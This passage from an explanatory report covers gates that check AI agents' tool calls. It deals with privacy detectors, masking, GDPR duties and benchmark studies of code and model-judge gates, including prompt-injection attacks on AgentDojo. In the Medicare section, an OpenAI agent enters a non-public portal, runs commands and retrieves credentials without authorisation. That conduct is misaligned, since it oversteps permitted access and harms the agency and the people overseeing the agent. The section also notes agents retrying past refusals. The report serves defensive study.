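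The retailer can get better results from the same detector by using the session labels to run it only on emails from sessions that have read a customer's record, and send the rest without running it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 emails come from such sessions, including all 100 that contain personal data. The detector still catches 95 of those 100, but it wrongly flags only 8 of the other 400 (2%). More than nine in ten flags are now correct, so blocking flagged emails is reasonable.

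Because there are so few false alarms, the retailer can also lower the threshold. If that raised recall to 99% and the false alarm rate to 10%, the gate would miss one disclosure instead of five and wrongly flag 40 emails. The same threshold would cause 990 false alarms if the gate checked all 10,000 emails.

Measuring recall takes a lot of work when personal data is rare. If 1% of emails contain personal data, someone has to read about 10,000 emails to find 100 that do. If the detector catches 95 of those 100, its true recall could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

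Ray points to conformal calibration, a method that uses such examples to choose a threshold that limits misses. Suppose the retailer has 99 emails that contain personal data and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. It ranks the detector's scores for the 99 and blocks any email that scores at or above the fifth-lowest. If a new email with personal data comes from the same mix as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and is missed is at most 5%.

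With only ten examples, the method can't keep the chance of a miss to 5% unless the gate blocks every email. Even if the retailer blocked every email that scored at or above the lowest score on the list, the chance of a miss would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. The guarantee also fails if someone deliberately rewrites the data to lower its score, because such emails no longer resemble the examples.

### Masking

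A gate that finds a card number in a useful email doesn't have to choose between sending the number and stopping the email. The platform can hide the number and send the rest. It might:

- remove the number completely, which is called redaction;
- mask part of it, leaving "card ending 4444";
- replace it with a stand-in such as `card_17`, which a trusted program can later exchange for the real number. This is called tokenisation.

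Google Cloud describes using such methods on both a model's input text and its output text. Masking the input gives stronger protection, because the model can't disclose a number it never received. In AWS's system, masking has to happen outside the policy engine, which can permit or deny a call but not change it. AWS's software sets aside a rule such as "redact it before the note is stored" instead of trying to translate it.

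Masking can also remove information that a task needs. If an address is replaced with "[ADDRESS]", a courier can't deliver the parcel. If a complaint mentions a customer and her sister, and both become "[NAME]", the agent can't tell which of them paid. If the recogniser mistakes the "Florence" in "Florence lamp" for a person, a stock announcement will refer to the "[NAME] lamp". Personal data that the recogniser misses may be more dangerous than it would be without masking, because a reviewer who sees several masked items may assume that the software has found everything.

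Stand-ins avoid most of these problems if the platform can identify from the database which fields to replace. The customer can become `person_1` and her sister `person_2`. The agent can write "Deliver order 4471 to {address}" without the model ever receiving the address, so no detector has to find it. The platform fills in the address only after the gate has confirmed that the email is going to the retailer's courier.

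### Rules for the retailer's emails

The gate on `send_email` can check the recipient, the session's labels and the recorded consent first, and run detectors only on emails that pass. Reasonable outcomes would be:

| Failed check | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Session has read a customer's order, and the recipient is neither that customer nor the courier | Hold | She may have a new address, or someone may be posing as her |
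| Session has read two customers' orders | Block | The agent can start a new session for each customer |
| Advertisement to a customer without recorded consent | Block | The advertisement can wait |
| Email to the courier departs from the fixed template | Block | The template contains everything the courier needs |
| Full card number that passes the Luhn check | Mask all but the last four digits | No customer needs the full number by email |
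| Recogniser finds a name in an email to an advertising seller | Hold | It may be a customer or the seller's own employee |
| Reply repeats the customer's own address unnecessarily | Advisory warning | She already knows it |
| Order records unavailable | Hold | The gate can't check the recipient |

Held emails need careful review. If someone writes from an unknown address asking for the delivery details of order 4471, the manager should contact the customer at the address on file. A confirmation from the new address wouldn't prove that the sender is the customer.

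### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The agent used an experimental internal model that did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the portal, where it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read anyone's medical records.

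Observers disagreed at first about whether this was a hack. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the agent got around blocks on the portal that told it "no". Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's archived code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may just have followed that route.

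Three days later, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. Both accounts may be partly right. An open entry point would explain how the agent got in without a password, but running commands and retrieving credentials go well beyond reading a public page.

A gate on the agent's side could have checked each web request before it left OpenAI's systems. A list of approved sites wouldn't have been enough, because the agent had a good reason to visit this portal. If the portal did send refusals, as Albanese said, the gate could have counted them and blocked further requests to that site after the third. This works when a refusal comes as a standard error code, but a deterministic gate may not detect one written as ordinary text on a page.

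OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key on a health reporting system in Victoria and used it to make queries. The agent-side gate could also have refused those queries by accepting only keys issued for the current task.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. An agent with only stored copies can't send a command to anyone's server. It also can't use a site that calculates tables on request, which may be the only source for some of the figures it needs.

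A gate on the portal's side could have accepted only named reports, with the year, region and medicine chosen from fixed lists, and refused everything else. It would have applied to every visitor, including any company's agent. The agency could also have kept credentials and internal files where the reporting program couldn't read them. Either measure needs someone to maintain it, and this was an old system. The responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. The portal also needed monitoring. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), investigators would examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

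A personal-data detector would probably have found little, since the statistics covered groups and no patient's record is known to have left the portal. Gates that controlled access would have been more useful here.

### What European data protection law requires

The GDPR applies to companies in the EU and to companies outside it that offer goods to people in the EU, so the retailer has to follow it if it sells lamps to customers in France. All five steps, from reading a record to deleting it, count as processing under Article 4. Three of the law's requirements affect how a company would design a gate, although the law doesn't mention gates.

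Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. A company has to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", considering the risk, the cost and the state of the art. By default, it may process only the data that each purpose needs, so a lookup tool should return only the necessary fields. The default also bars it from making personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned intervenes, and a gate before publication helps prevent that. Article 25 gives pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with stand-ins, as an example of a suitable measure. The data is still personal data for the retailer, because the retailer can change the stand-ins back to the real names.

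Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions the person has explicitly consented to, but in both cases the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Blocking an email would rarely have a legal or similarly significant effect. A gate that permanently refused someone credit could, and the retailer would then need someone who reads the gate's verdicts before approving them and has the authority to change them.

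Articles 33 and 34 cover breaches, which include accidental disclosure and deletion. The company must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company generally has to tell the people affected too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches.

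The notice has to describe the kind of data and, where possible, how many people it concerns. A gate's log can supply this if it records which customer's data went to which recipient. The log should contain identifiers rather than the full text of each email, or it becomes another store of personal data to protect.

The Medicare case shows how slow and uncertain this can be without good records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. The email went to a public inbox, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

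Australia now plans to regulate such incidents directly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government announced a new AI safety regulator in November. The regulator could penalise AI companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. This reporting duty could apply when an agent takes credentials and internal files but no personal data, a case that a law limited to personal data might not cover.

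## What measurements show about gates

Experiments can show how often agents propose forbidden calls, how often a gate's rule is wrong, and whether an agent still finishes its work when a gate can refuse its calls. No experiment is needed to confirm that a gate that compares refunds with prices will refuse a $600 refund on a $60 purchase every time.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented AgentSpec, an early system of this kind, in 2025. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and an action to enforce. Reddy and colleagues credit AgentSpec and AEGIS with showing that software can enforce rules before a call runs. They studied whether a gate can also help an agent complete more tasks.

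### Fifty airline tasks and four gates

The study uses the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks. In each one, a second model plays a customer, and the benchmark compares the airline's database at the end with the correct result. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, attempted every task five times without gates and five times with them. The gates enforced four rules:

- A cancellation has to qualify under the airline's conditions on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
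- A baggage change has to count the free bags correctly and may not remove bags against the policy.
- The number of passengers on a booking can't change.
- The agent has to read a record before changing it.

The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) without gates and 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (margin of error 4.0 to 21.2). Reddy and colleagues then ran 15 new attempts per task, and success rose from 30.8% without gates to 43.1% with them, a gain of 12.3 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in individual runs, although the new attempts used the same tasks.

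Refusing calls helps an agent succeed because 78% of the failures observed were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. If the agent cancels a ticket that doesn't qualify, the tool reports a successful cancellation, and the agent has no reason to look for a mistake. A gate returns an error while the booking is still intact, so the agent can tell the customer that the ticket doesn't qualify.

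The gains came mostly from tasks where a gate blocked something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, as its probability of succeeding at a task in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so the false time doesn't affect the check. Agents with gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

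The benchmark also favours blocking. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks call for a refusal. If those tasks required only a refusal, a gate that blocked every change could pass 48% of the benchmark, more than the four gates achieved. The success rate alone therefore can't show that the gates blocked the right calls.

### Which blocks were right

Reddy and colleagues checked this by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. They counted a block as right if the solution also avoids that call. The audit combines several runs and includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they tried but left out of the main set:

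| Gate | Blocks | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that are right. The baggage gate is as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a change that was part of the correct solution.

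The researchers also removed one gate at a time from the set of five. Success fell by 2 points when they removed the cancellation gate and rose by 3 to 6 points when they removed any of the others. They conclude that the cancellation gate is responsible for nearly all of the 12-point improvement. That is probably right, given the gate's precision, but the 2-point drop is much smaller than the improvement. They report no margins of error for these results, so it is hard to say exactly how much each gate contributed.

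### Domains where the gates added nothing

The shop tools in τ²-bench already enforce most of their own rules, so a gate can add little. On eight shop tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 of 64 with them. Most of this small drop came from a coding error that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

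The measured benefit also depends on the tasks chosen. On eight airline tasks selected because they often cause forbidden calls, the gain was 30.0 points, more than twice the gain on all 50. A company that tests a gate only on its worst cases will overestimate how much the gate helps in ordinary use.

Reddy and colleagues also tried the four gates with a stronger model, gpt-5.2, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. With the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the team did not repeat the test. The gates blocked calls in 43 of the model's 250 attempts, so it still proposed changes that the gates forbid. On three tasks where the gates blocked calls, the model did worse with the gates than without them.

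Both models, gpt-4o-mini from 2024 and gpt-5.2 from 2025, are now old. Gates helped in only one domain, and the study tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout, so they may suit those tasks unusually well. The study didn't test whether a more forceful prompt about the same rules would work as well as gates. Such a prompt is unlikely to help when a customer lies about the booking time, because the agent then has the wrong facts, but it might prevent other failures.

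### Newer tests on the same benchmark

Several later studies have tested other gates on τ²-bench with newer models. None uses the same four gates, so they test the general idea more than the original result.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to translate written policies into rules, which ordinary code then checked and enforced. They tested this gate on an agent running Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. On airline tasks, the share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) without the gate to 2.6% (3 of 116) with it. Permitted changes fell only from 119 to 113, so almost all of the drop in total changes came from fewer violations. The agent's chance of succeeding two, three or four times in a row rose clearly, but the improvement on a single attempt was not statistically significant.

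The 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the policy's rule that customers must confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the figure drops to 36.8%. On the shop tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% under the strict reading. This is consistent with the earlier finding that gates added nothing there, because the shop's tools don't check whether the customer has agreed.

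The study also shows that enforcing a model-written rule without checking it is risky. The model turned the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the user was authenticated. The checking code repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules for similar faults.

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model likewise wrote 16 rules from the airline policy. No executed change broke them in a replay of 100 conversations with the gate. The rules also allowed all 49 database changes in the benchmark's correct solutions. This is better than the hand-written baggage gate's result, so rules written by a model aren't necessarily worse.

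In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found no gain in task success. They wrote the gate's 45 rules in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and tested five Qwen models on the airline, shop and telephone-company tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it. Average success fell from 72.7% without the gate to 68.9% with it. The forbidden changes occurred in only 28 of about 1,400 conversations, so the gate had few failures to prevent.

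### What agents do after a refusal

A gate can stop a forbidden call without helping the agent find a permitted one. On one of the airline tasks, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. *MENTOR* (2026) describes this as the most common failure observed with other gates. When a refusal gives no guidance, the agent repeats the call or tries other forbidden ones until it reaches its call limit.

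More informative refusals seem to help. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and suggested what to do. With the fuller message, the number of recovered actions rose from 34 to 48, and average task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%. Four of the five models improved, but the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

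Whether an agent recovers from a blocked action also depends on whether it has another way to do the task. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien, which writes a new policy for each task, on two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, which has long tasks in office and programming software, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, which has shorter tasks such as paying bills and answering email, only 17 of 54 refusals led to a permitted call. Most of those refusals blocked the main action of the task, such as changing the amount of a scheduled payment, so the agent had nothing else to try.

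A refusal also prompts the agent to reconsider, which might help even if the gate's rule were useless. *Think Before You Act* tests this for JevAct, its combination of code and a judge, using a control that rejected each proposed database change once without checking it. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50.0% of airline tasks with this control, the same as with no gate, and on 72.0% with the real gate. For gpt-oss-120b, the prompt to reconsider apparently accounted for the improvement, since the control and the real gate both raised the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts from 32% to 42%.

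JevAct's results also vary between models. The share of airline tasks solved on all three attempts rose for four models and fell for two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 72% to 76%, a gain of two tasks out of 50.

The policy also covers only some of an agent's mistakes. Of the 101 incorrect changes the researchers labelled, 42 failed none of the questions that JevAct derived from the policy, because those questions don't cover what the user asked for. A gate for the retailer could similarly allow a refund that is within the limit but for the wrong lamp.

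### Tests with deliberate attacks

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS, which searches tool calls for 22 text patterns associated with attacks. It blocked all 48 attacks, but they chose the attacks themselves from documented techniques. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The researchers acknowledge that new kinds of attack may get through.

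AEGIS also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database searches with "or" in their conditions, the kind used to find orders that are late or damaged. An agent that makes many such searches would probably be wrongly blocked more often. AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes at least a second to reply.

The analysis of Sapien tested the gate more strictly, with Tiffany and colleagues assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They took attackers' goals from AgentDojo and looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve them. Depending on the model that wrote the policies, Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for a simple list of permitted tools.

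On Toolathlon, Sapien stopped only 64.6% of 212 attacks, because the attackers could use the same tools as the task. Most of the attacks it missed depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false summary. With the policies in place, agents finished only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Checking a call against the code took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task.

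Yu and colleagues ran live attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without a gate, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded, and none of 288 succeeded with one. The gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. It also blocked a legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in the bill. With the gate, success on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In eight of the 288 attacks, the agent was still tricked into paying the wrong person, but the rule allowed the payment because the user had already dealt with that person.

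A gate can also reduce successful attacks by preventing most useful work. In another experiment, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks in DTap, a benchmark of such attacks, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### Model judges in live runs

Ray tested gates that rely on a model judge. He ran a small agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 AgentDojo episodes, first without a gate and then with each of two judges that could stop its calls. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, four did, but that judge stopped 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

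Some of the reduction came simply from stopping so many calls. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, blocking 78% of calls at random would leave about ten of the 45 attacks. The judge did better than that, but with a serious downside for the user. A larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, stopped only 12% of calls and left task success at 24.3%. With that judge, 30 attacks succeeded, and the reduction from 45 could be due to chance.

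Ray then compared runs of the same 389 episodes, each pairing a task with an attack, with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and five succeeded only when it was on. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which occurred in the airline study even at temperature zero. A gate can also help an attack succeed, because the refusal becomes part of the text the agent reads. The agent may then choose another tool or return to the page with the attacker's instructions.

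A judge's error rate on recorded calls can mislead because a live agent can retry after a block. Suppose a judge blocks 90% of forbidden payments in a recording. If the agent stops after the first block, 10% of the forbidden payments it attempts will go through. If it rewords the request and tries up to three more times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that a forbidden payment goes through rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Retries can also make a judge look better in live use, because a legitimate payment that was wrongly blocked may go through on the second attempt.

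*Think Before You Act* reports that the largest version of its judge caught 32 of 101 incorrect database changes taken from recordings, while the smallest caught none. In live airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 84.0% of the time with the largest judge, 86.0% with the smallest and 79.3% without a gate. JevAct's code checks ran with both judges and may account for most of the improvement.

### Comparing the results

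An empty cell in the table means there is no directly comparable figure. The error rates have different denominators. For example, 63 of 320 is the share of blocks that were wrong, while 1.4% is the share of correct changes that the code would have blocked. A miss is a forbidden action that ran or would have run, or an attack that succeeded.

| Study | Kind of check | Test set | Misses | False blocks | Task success without and with the gate |
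|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | Code | 50 airline tasks | | 63 of 320 blocks, five gates, several runs | 29.6%, 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-5.2 | Code | 50 airline tasks | | | 61.2%, 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Code | AgentDojo banking | 0 of 288 attacks | | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Code | τ²-bench, three domains | 0 forbidden calls | | 72.7%, 68.9% |
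| *Think Before You Act*, GPT-4.1 | Code only | Airline tasks | | 1.4% of correct changes | 50.0%, 68.0% |
| *Think Before You Act*, GPT-4.1 | Judge only | Airline tasks | 69 of 101 incorrect changes | 2 of 159 correct changes | 50.0%, 57.1% |
| *Think Before You Act*, GPT-4.1 | Code and judge | Airline tasks | | | 50.0%, 72.0% |
| Tiffany and colleagues | Mostly code, new for each task | AgentDojo | 4.8% to 6.8% of 949 attacks, by analysis | | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |
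| Yuan and colleagues | Text patterns | 48 attacks, 500 harmless calls | 0 of 48 | 6 of 500 | |
| Ray, smaller judge | Model judge | 949 AgentDojo episodes | 4 attacks, against 45 without a gate | | 25.4%, 18.0% |
| Ray, larger judge | Model judge | 949 AgentDojo episodes | 30 attacks, against 45 without a gate | | 25.4%, 24.3% |

Most of these rows can't show whether code works better than a judge, because the agents and tasks differ. The three JevAct rows allow a fairer comparison because they share the same agent and tasks. Code alone raised success by 18 points, the judge alone by about 7, and the two together by 22. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, so the 4-point gain from adding the judge to the code amounts to two tasks.
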